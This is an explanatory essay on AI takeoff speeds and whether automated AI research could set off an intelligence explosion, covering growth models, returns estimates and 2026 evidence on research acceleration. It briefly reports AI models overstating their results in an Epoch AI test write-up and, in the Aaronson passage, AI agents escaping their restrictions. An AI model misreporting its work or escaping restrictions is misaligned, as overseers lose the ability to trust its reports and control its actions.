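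Some months after their debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano found a bet on whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by the middle of the decade. Yudkowsky thought this a little more likely than Christiano did, and Alexander advised his readers to move slightly towards Yudkowsky's view if it happened. Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard in 2024, and both DeepMind and OpenAI announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. Yudkowsky was closer on the date. But AI took about a year to go from silver to gold, which is slower than the overnight jump he would expect, though faster than a very gradual rise through the range of human ability.

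In 2022, Alexander concluded that Christiano was right overall, but that readers should move toward Yudkowsky's view. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a 69% chance that takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test, about four points less than before the debate. In a small survey of readers, the median answer moved from 5 to 7 on a scale where 9 meant strong agreement with Yudkowsky. The economic sign that Christiano and Yudkowsky both accepted has not yet appeared, as world output grew by only about 3% in 2025.

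## Could AI that does AI research set off an intelligence explosion?

Evolution and past inventions give some idea of how often abilities jump, but not of how fast AI would improve if AI itself did the research. Better AI supplies more research labour, but each further improvement takes more labour to find than the last. An intelligence explosion can happen only if the labour grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. Economists have studied this relationship for technology in general since the 1990s, and people who study AI have borrowed their equations.

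### A workforce of copies

Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2026 briefing from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes what could happen once AI can do their jobs. A company could run many copies of an AI system at once, which might add the equivalent of millions of researchers. The copies would help build a better system. If the new system needs less computing power for the same work, the same data centres can run more copies of it, so the next round starts with a larger workforce. AI already does a growing share of this research, but people still direct it.

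Eth and Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that better software could drive the whole loop on existing hardware. They have in mind better neural network designs, training methods, and data, as well as better "scaffolding", the ordinary software that surrounds a model and gives it tools. They conclude that the first AI able to do all AI research might produce far more advanced systems within months, even without more chips.

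Davidson had already estimated the size of the workforce in a 2023 model he built at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In one example, a company trains a human-level AI with 10^32 arithmetic operations over four months, so its hardware performs about 10^25 operations a second. If one copy needs 10^16 a second to run, a tenth of that hardware can run 100 million copies. Davidson guessed that 20,000 good researchers were then taking about two years to double the efficiency of AI software, which is 40,000 years of work. He multiplied this by 100 to allow for ideas becoming harder to find, which gives four million years. The 100 million copies could do that much work in about two weeks if they could divide it perfectly, but Davidson estimated that the first doubling of efficiency would take about a month.

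In the full model, AI took about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Superintelligence followed within another year. The three-year figure depended heavily on a guess about how much more computing power, adjusted for better software, an AI would need to do all jobs than to do a fifth of them. Davidson's range ran from ten times to a billion times as much, with most weight near ten thousand times. The model's dates are outdated. It placed human-level AI in about 2043 and a surge of investment in about 2034, but the surge was well under way by 2025. Its method has lasted better, and later models still include AI labour working against diminishing returns.

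### When does each doubling come sooner than the last?

The simplest equation for the loop, and the starting point of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is AI ability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, r, describes how strongly ability affects that speed. If r is 0, ability has no effect on speed, and A rises by the same amount every year. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and growth is exponential.

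After A doubles, the next doubling requires twice as large an increase, but A grows 2^r times as fast, so each doubling takes 2/2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Growth exponent r | First five doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain | Total for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2, 20.9 | 242 months | no limit |
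| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 120 months | no limit |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9, 6.9 | 70 months | 93 months |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | just under 24 months | 24 months |

When r is 2, the doublings get shorter and their total time never exceeds 24 months. The curve has a vertical asymptote at month 24, and A passes every finite level before then. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Something would stop the growth first, though the equation might still fit a long stretch of it. When r is 0.8, ability keeps rising indefinitely, but each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. A thousandfold gain takes 20 years when r is 0.8 and less than six when r is 1.2, so a small error in r can change the forecast substantially.

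To see what determines r, Ord uses an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. λ, which is at most 1, measures how well they work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. β, which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate a given workforce can achieve by about 29%.

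With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β. That is below 1, so doublings lengthen. Jones explained steady technological growth by adding a growing population. But AI can supply its own population. Ord follows Davidson and other economists in letting A stand for efficiency, the amount of research labour that AI supplies per unit of computing power. If C is the computing power and AI does all the research, then L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

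dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the original equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is explosive when λ is greater than β, meaning that the gain from extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the work. For example, r is 1.2 if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, but 0.8 if those values are swapped.

The result assumes that AI does all the research and that efficiency is a fair proxy for intelligence. Ord calls the outcome a "labour explosion", because the equation describes a growing number of equally clever workers. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also spend effort on becoming more intelligent. His view is reasonable if large numbers of ordinary researchers can make up for a shortage of brilliant ones, which is far from certain.

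### Returns to software research

λ and β are hard to measure separately, but past data can reveal their ratio. Under Jones's equation, the percentage growth rate of A stays constant only if L^λ and A^β grow equally fast. So during a period of steady growth, each doubling of research effort goes with λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio is what Eth and Davidson mean by the returns to software research: the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. To estimate it, they divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, using the number of human researchers as a measure of effort.

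The threshold is again 1. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling the effort makes the software 2.1 times as efficient. The same chips now supply 2.1 times as much labour, which is slightly more than the next round needs. If the software became only 1.8 times as efficient, each round would supply less labour than the next one needs, and progress would slow.

An estimate of the returns can show whether the loop would accelerate, but not how fast. That depends on the growth exponent, which is easy to confuse with the returns because both pass 1 when λ passes β. The exponent exceeds 1 by β × (returns − 1), so the same returns can go with very different speeds. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the returns are 2 and the exponent is 1.5, and a first doubling of 12 months leads to an asymptote after 41 months. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the returns are still 2, but the exponent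 is 1.1, and the same first doubling leads to an asymptote after 15 years. Someone who mistook returns of 2 for an exponent of 2 would expect the asymptote after two years in both cases.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates, which fall on both sides of the threshold of 1. Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated 0.83 from the history of computer chess. Two estimates from computer vision are close to 1.2. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, the only range that lies wholly above 1.

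All these estimates share the weakness of counting only people, which credits the researchers of the past decade with whatever was achieved by the much greater computing power they gained every year. In an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, the number of AI researchers would grow without any additional chips.

### Computing power and training time

Automating AI research takes computing power for experiments as well as for running the automated researchers. With a fixed stock of chips, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. Eth and Davidson treat this bottleneck as one of two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion.

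Its importance depends on how well extra research labour can replace experiments. Suppose the two contribute equally, so that doubling either one alone multiplies research output by about 1.4. Software research with returns of 1.5 when labour and experiments grow together would then have returns of only 0.75 when labour grows alone. If labour can't replace experiments at all, extra labour soon adds nothing. Tadepalli cites estimates by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu that range from almost no substitution to easy substitution, too wide a range to settle the matter.

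Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also reduced the compute that experiments need. If an experiment needs half as much compute each time AI becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the returns in the example go back to 1.5. This argument works for questions that researchers can answer with small models, but it is weaker for ideas that they have to test at the scale of the largest training runs.

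Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Tadepalli uses, provide evidence that scale matters. They retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations and estimated how much computing power each innovation saved. Training efficiency rose nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and a factor of about 2,700 of that came from changes that help more as training runs get larger. All other changes contributed a factor of 2.6 over the eleven years. If they are right, most of the past improvement in software depended on growing hardware, and automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips couldn't count on repeating it.

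The other obstacle is that training a new generation of AI can take months, however quickly its designers think. More efficient training can shorten the wait, and some improvements, such as better scaffolding, need no new training run. But a developer who makes training twice as efficient can halve the training time only by keeping the model's ability the same. Using some of the gain to make the model more capable shortens training less, and using all of it that way leaves training as long as before.

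### How short can a round get?

The equation dA/dt = kA^r leaves out the time that each round of the loop takes. It treats improvement as continuous, so that every tiny gain in ability immediately speeds up the search for the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can ever become vertical.

For example, if r is 2, A starts at 1, and A improves only once every six months, then each round adds six months' progress at the speed set by the previous system.

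| Month | Continuous feedback | One round every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.64 |
| 18 | 4 | 2.31 |
| 24 | no finite value | 3.65 |
| 30 | – | 6.99 |
| 36 | – | 19.2 |
| 42 | – | 111 |
| 48 | – | 3,202 |

At month 24, when the continuous curve becomes vertical, the stepped version is below four times its starting level. It never becomes vertical, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. But it grows faster than any exponential. In the six months after the table ends, A would rise from about 3,200 to more than two million.

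Ord proves that growth becomes vertical only if ability has no ceiling and the rounds of improvement shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Rounds of a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, add up to one year. Rounds of a half, a third and a quarter of a year, and so on, shorten too slowly, because their total grows without limit. The amount gained per round hardly matters. Growth will become vertical even if each round adds the same amount, provided the rounds shorten fast enough, but it never will if every round takes the same time, however much each one adds.

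In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, described a loop in which each round of progress takes less time than the last. Suppose AI researchers design the chips they run on, and each generation of chips is twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. If this continued, infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. But manufacturing each generation of chips also takes time, which can't shrink to zero.

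Ord thinks every important loop has a minimum time per round. Redesigning the machines that print chips takes decades, and improving the main training run takes months. An AI can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. He thinks AI could plausibly improve exponentially at the pace of human research, then faster than exponentially as automation shortens the rounds, then exponentially again at the much faster pace of machines once the rounds can't get any shorter. It would then level off near some limit of the hardware, the algorithms or the training data.

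This argument depends on the generation time having a floor, which seems a safe assumption. It makes a vertical curve much less likely but has little bearing on the danger, since the stepped example is frightening enough. It also limits what anyone can learn from early measurements. If AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and kept speeding up in this way, growth would never become vertical, though many people would conclude from those three months that a vertical asymptote lay ahead. Observers also can't rule out an asymptote by measuring returns over a short period, because it depends on how the returns and the generation time change later.

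### When AI can do only part of the research

In the equations so far, quantity can replace quality. If they are right, enough first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, finds this implausible and offers a model that separates quality from quantity.

Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of them that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Progress needs every task, so doing one very well only partly makes up for doing another slowly. People work on the tasks AI can't do. Under Tadepalli's central value for how easily tasks can replace one another, if AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research output to at most about six times what people would produce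 alone. The ceiling is about 370 times at 90% of tasks and about 130,000 times at 99%. If tasks can't replace one another at all, the three ceilings are 2, 10 and 100 times.

An intelligence explosion needs AI's capability and efficiency to both improve fast enough, and the slower of the two determines the long-run pace. Without gains in capability, a shortage of people holds back progress, and without gains in efficiency, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

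Tadepalli measures each by its returns, as Eth and Davidson do. For efficiency, he estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold, which puts the returns at 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Capability is harder, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. He uses the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes half the time. Since 2023 this horizon has doubled every 131 days, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software. He then looks at how long skilled people took on 96 of METR's test tasks and assumes that the work in AI research is spread over long and short tasks in the same way. On that basis, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before, and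 he estimates the returns for capability at 3.45.

Each input is uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible values. In 49% of them, both returns were above 1 and an explosion followed. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. The 49% is the share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and he says it is not the probability of an explosion.

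The rate of efficiency progress influences the result most. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest progress led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest progress did. His central value pools four estimates. Dividing each by the same growth in staff shows how far apart they are.

| What became cheaper | Gain per year | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|
| Running openly available models at a fixed score on hard science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
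| Training language models to a fixed standard | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training image classifiers to a fixed standard | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training language models, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The first estimate is closest to the model's required input, because the cost of running AI determines how many automated researchers a company can afford. But it is based on a small set of AI models over about a year and a half. If the last estimate, by Gundlach and colleagues, accurately reflects progress on fixed hardware, the loop is far too weak to set off an intelligence explosion.

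The figure for capability is less secure than it looks. METR's tasks go up to only about 16 hours of human work, so Tadepalli has to assume that the pattern continues for research projects that last months. Ord warns that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that AI had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology, doubts that research consists only of such tasks. He expects AI to take over the tasks that people understand well enough to specify, while people keep the essential but hard-to-specify work between those tasks.

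If Narayanan is right, the share of research that needs people stops shrinking at some point. In Tadepalli's model, that rules out an endless acceleration but not a very large one. If 5% of the work always needed people, output could reach at most about 2,200 times the human level at the central value for how easily tasks can replace one another, or 20 times if tasks can't replace one another at all.

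Tadepalli's model also leaves out experiments, and including them could make an explosion less likely. In the other direction, it treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at one task, although some forecasters expect such judgement to be the main cause of an explosion. The model can't describe fully automated research either, because it always leaves some tasks for people.

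### How strong is the loop now?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, gives a much lower figure. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve extremely quickly by the standards of other technologies, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it and that he may be doing so too.

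Naam's figure draws on the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues. They trace each route by which better AI speeds up AI research and multiply the strengths of its links. For example, if AI that is 10% better raises research output by 5%, and 10% more research raises the rate of improvement by 4%, the links have strengths of 0.5 and 0.4, which gives the loop a strength of 0.2. If the loop needs a strength of 1, it is five times too weak. In Cunningham and colleagues' own rough calculation, the loops can't yet sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

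Naam's conclusion holds only if current data are a good guide to how strong the loop will be once AI does the research alone. That is doubtful, because the loop should strengthen as AI takes over more of the work. If AI supplies a tenth of research labour, making it twice as efficient adds 10% to the total. If it supplies all the labour, the same improvement doubles the total. So a loop that is five or ten times too weak while people do most of the research could be strong enough later, even if ideas stay just as hard to find. Tadepalli's efficiency returns of 1.07 and Naam's estimate therefore measure different things.

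Naam replies that progress needs exponentially more resources just to continue at the same rate, so part of any gain from AI labour would go into keeping up the current pace. The studies of returns already allow for this effect, which β describes, but they estimate its size from years when easier ideas were still available.

Large numbers of AI researchers may also be less productive than the simplest calculations imply. Narayanan points out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release products only moderately faster. He adds that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and that AI could make this worse because researchers who use the same models tend to have the same ideas. In Jones's equation, a million copies of one system might have a very low λ. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*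 (2026), Naam also doubts that running many AI agents in parallel will bring dramatic gains in ability. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects rapid progress for a year or more and agrees that AI is helping to improve itself, but he doesn't think this will lead to a fast takeoff.

The experience of software teams is good evidence about the present, when people still have to check and combine what AI produces, but weaker evidence about a system that could run the whole research process. However, the most optimistic calculations assume that such a system already exists and that many copies of it would think differently enough to be worth running.

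AI progress could become dangerously fast even if the loop never sustains itself. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economist Noah Smith takes no side on whether an explosion will happen, but doubts that the debate about AI safety should revolve around it. Ord gives the example of automation that makes research ten times faster and then provides no further speedup. Progress would follow the same curve as before, without an explosion, but each year would bring advances that would otherwise have taken a decade.

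## What has AI progress looked like up to late 2026?

During 2026, AI companies began to publish figures on how much of their research AI does, and Anthropic let outside evaluators study its internal records. These figures can replace some of the guesses in models of an intelligence explosion. They all indicate that progress has sped up, but by different amounts. Most of them cover work with clear right answers.

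### Longer tasks, in tests and at work

METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024. In *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk at CBMM, an MIT research centre, a speaker extended that trend and predicted that AI would manage a full day's intellectual work in early 2027. AI reached that point about a year sooner, when METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. The horizon is much shorter for work that needs reliability. At an 80% success rate, the same model's horizon was only 1 hour 10 minutes.

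The best models have since become hard to measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research were rising quickly and getting harder to measure. Once a model completes nearly all the hardest tasks in a test, its score can't show how far its abilities exceed them, so a sudden jump would be easiest to miss at the top of the scale.

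AI systems do less well on real research work than on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools, completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Yet in February, METR had estimated that one of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.3-Codex, could succeed half the time on test tasks of six and a half hours. A model that can do that should complete far more than 23% of tasks half as long. The gap is probably because test tasks come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, which real tasks often lack.

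The 46% is also an average over very different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If research needs every kind of work, the kinds agents do worst will hold back the rest. The average also depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. It could rise simply because researchers learned to avoid hopeless tasks, or understate the improvement because they began assigning harder ones.

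Use of AI has grown even faster than its success rate. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported that AI was doing 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision by August, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, and the heaviest users used up to $23,000 worth a day, according to Udinmwen. But higher spending doesn't necessarily mean more progress, because some of it may pay for work that produces nothing useful.

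In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, asked models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models already knew of the human method and did better, but still didn't fully solve the task, so a lack of ideas can't have been the only obstacle.

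This was a single task, and both companies have released stronger models since. But it is the most direct test so far of the step that recursive self-improvement depends on. AI did badly on it, although in the same month AI completed nearly half of OpenAI's shorter research tasks.

### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

Success on individual tasks doesn't show how much faster AI as a whole is improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure that directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably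 improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

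METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of it, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the increase, its pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, where researchers described only "signs of life".

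Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment and disclosed the redactions, so its judgement deserves weight. Still, readers have to take the 80% figure almost entirely on trust, and that figure matters more than the doubling for the question of an intelligence explosion.

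### One jump or a lasting change of pace?

A single large improvement can raise average progress over a year without making later progress any faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit this pattern. Their scores jumped when the company introduced Mythos, a larger class of model than its earlier Opus line, but the pace of progress could have been the same before and after. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule out this explanation because their scores continued to climb steeply.

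In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) reanalyzes the same graph and finds that the data fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That would still be a clear acceleration, but smaller than METR's main figure. With so few models to fit, moving one release date by a month can noticeably change the slope.

The combined revenue of AI companies can grow faster each year even if no company's growth rate rises. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If a company that grows tenfold every year starts with a tenth of the total, and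 the rest grows 3.5-fold every year, the total grows about 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. This growth may not last. Fortune (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, described the company's revenue as roughly unchanged over the two months to late November.

METR's result surprised even people who study the question closely. Mowshowitz notes, for example, that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. An error of that size is a reason to take faster scenarios more seriously, though one surprising year doesn't show that progress will be even faster the next.

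### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold is met when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

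Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the report, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

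In early November, Anthropic wrote in an S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had done so. Anthropic said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on its observations of current ones. The announcement is therefore a forecast by people with unusually good information, and it adds little to METR's measurement. An early trigger makes sense for a safety policy because precautions take time to prepare, but it is weaker as evidence of acceleration because a company about to sell shares may gain from appearing to make rapid progress.

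### How much faster are the researchers?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, asks how much AI must be speeding up individual researchers if overall progress has doubled. Progress comes from computing power and better software. If each used to supply half of it, and computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Software research needs labour and experiments. If both matter equally and only labour increases, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates that AI must be speeding up individual researchers very roughly tenfold.

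Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which fits, but such reports are poor evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised a survey in Anthropic's earlier risk report for its small sample and its framing, and pointed to research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

Cotra thinks that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her arithmetic can also support a slower forecast. If ten times as much labour only doubles the pace of progress, experiments, hardware and diminishing returns are offsetting most of the gain. By the same simple model, quadrupling the original pace would take 49 times the original labour, even if ideas got no harder to find. No company could hire that many good researchers, but one might be able to run that many copies of an AI, provided they could do the whole job.

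### Mathematics went from weak to superhuman in three years

In mathematics, AI has already gone from poor to better than the best humans. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes this progress year by year. In 2023, language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024, they could barely solve problems from school mathematics competitions, though specialised systems did better. In 2025, AI achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026, it began to solve open problems posed by Paul Erdős, though some had attracted little attention or had near-solutions in older papers.

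At about that time, Epoch AI asked the mathematician Daniel Litt whether there was convincing evidence that AI was speeding up mathematical research, and whether it could ever solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. In September, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. According to Patel, this took 88 hours. The mathematician Matt Baker reports in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that news had come the week before of an AI-produced, computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. By December, *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) listed the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis among the results that AI had proved.

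AI progress in mathematics looks gradual in terms of ability, but much more sudden in terms of its effect on the field. Each stronger system came after weaker ones, and anyone who watched the competition results could see where they were heading. Yet AI's influence on research was debatable at the start of 2026, and by the autumn it was settling the field's most famous questions. Christiano had expected AI to pass through the human range slowly on many tasks. It did pass through that range in mathematics, but took only about two years to get from school competitions to beyond the best professionals.

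Warning signs have appeared, but they haven't settled the argument. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago his sceptical colleagues would have named AI solving Millennium Prize problems as a sign that it was time to panic. They would also have named AI agents escaping their restrictions, which has happened too. Aaronson complains that people now respond to each sign by naming a later one. The signs of a gradual takeoff therefore serve as warnings only for people who have decided in advance what would count.

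AI's lead in mathematics also has limits. It has been strongest at proving or disproving statements that people had already formulated. In an essay that Patel quotes, Ord sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover profound new areas of study. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines how progress might stall even if AI became superhuman at the subject. He doesn't predict this, but he thinks an enormous increase in mathematical output has begun, and that increase may not bring more understanding.

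### Will AI research follow mathematics?

In early 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, still thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

Patel argues that AI's strengths in mathematics are extreme persistence and the ability to connect ideas from fields that few people know equally well. He thinks AI research rewards these strengths even more. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, so proofs of thousands of minor conjectures are of limited use to them, whereas AI companies want training methods that work and care little whether anyone understands why. He cites the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which appeared in 2017. Researchers had already recognised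 the value of its main ingredient, attention, and an AI researcher he knows argues that somebody could have invented the whole design two years earlier. If many such combinations remain undiscovered, AI could find them quickly by searching tirelessly.

The argument also requires that a computer can check the results of AI research. Patel's main example is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, which is easy to measure and is what basic training tries to improve. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) suggests other measures, such as how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. Patel expects progress on such measures to carry over to other tasks, because it has before. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it also worked for images. AI that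 was good only at AI research could therefore produce AI that was good at everything, with as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replies that choosing the measure is most of the work. People have to turn a vague aim into a score that a model can't cheat on, then build the data and practice tasks to go with it. Patel answers that much of this is ordinary machine-learning research. In a study he ran with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, improvements in training data between 2019 and 2026 explained more of the progress in basic training than improvements in network design did. Most of the data gains came from better filtering and better ways to generate artificial text, which don't need experts in other fields. His answer is good for basic training but less convincing for skills such as judgement or management, where nobody has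 a score as trustworthy as a proof checker.

Another reader, who uses AI all day at work, said he sees nothing like the productivity Patel describes. Patel largely agrees about present systems, saying AI is still worse than people at almost everything. His forecast depends on AI research being an exception, but the same weakness could also matter inside an AI company. In Patel's interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes educational math films, they discuss why real tasks fit poorly into the practice environments developers use for training, and how it can take a century to see the value of a conceptual breakthrough.

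The comparison with mathematics is weakest when it comes to checking results. A computer can check a finished proof, but a new training method has to work in long, expensive training runs, and small trials may favor the wrong methods. Epoch AI's test was close to the ideal case for Patel's argument, because it gave models a well-defined AI research problem with a measurable result. Even so, the models that didn't already know the human method recovered at most 15% of its gain. But such a score can rise quickly. Someone who had judged AI's mathematical ability by its competition results in 2024 would have badly underestimated what it could do two years later.

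### Current forecasts

Forecasters who expect advanced AI soon now disagree mostly about takeoff. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't worried about extinction expect human-level AI within a few years but think it will take much longer to transform the physical world. Large surveys mostly collect dates, so they don't capture this disagreement. The survey that Sarma and colleagues review had a median of 2047, 13 years earlier than the survey a year before, but experts could agree on that date and still expect very different takeoffs.

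Individual forecasts are more specific. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discuss whether better software alone will set off an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports his own odds and those of others.

| Forecaster, November 2026 | Forecast |
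|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Over 50% for a software-driven explosion within about three years; full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Erdil | 10–20% for the same explosion; median date of 2040 for full automation |
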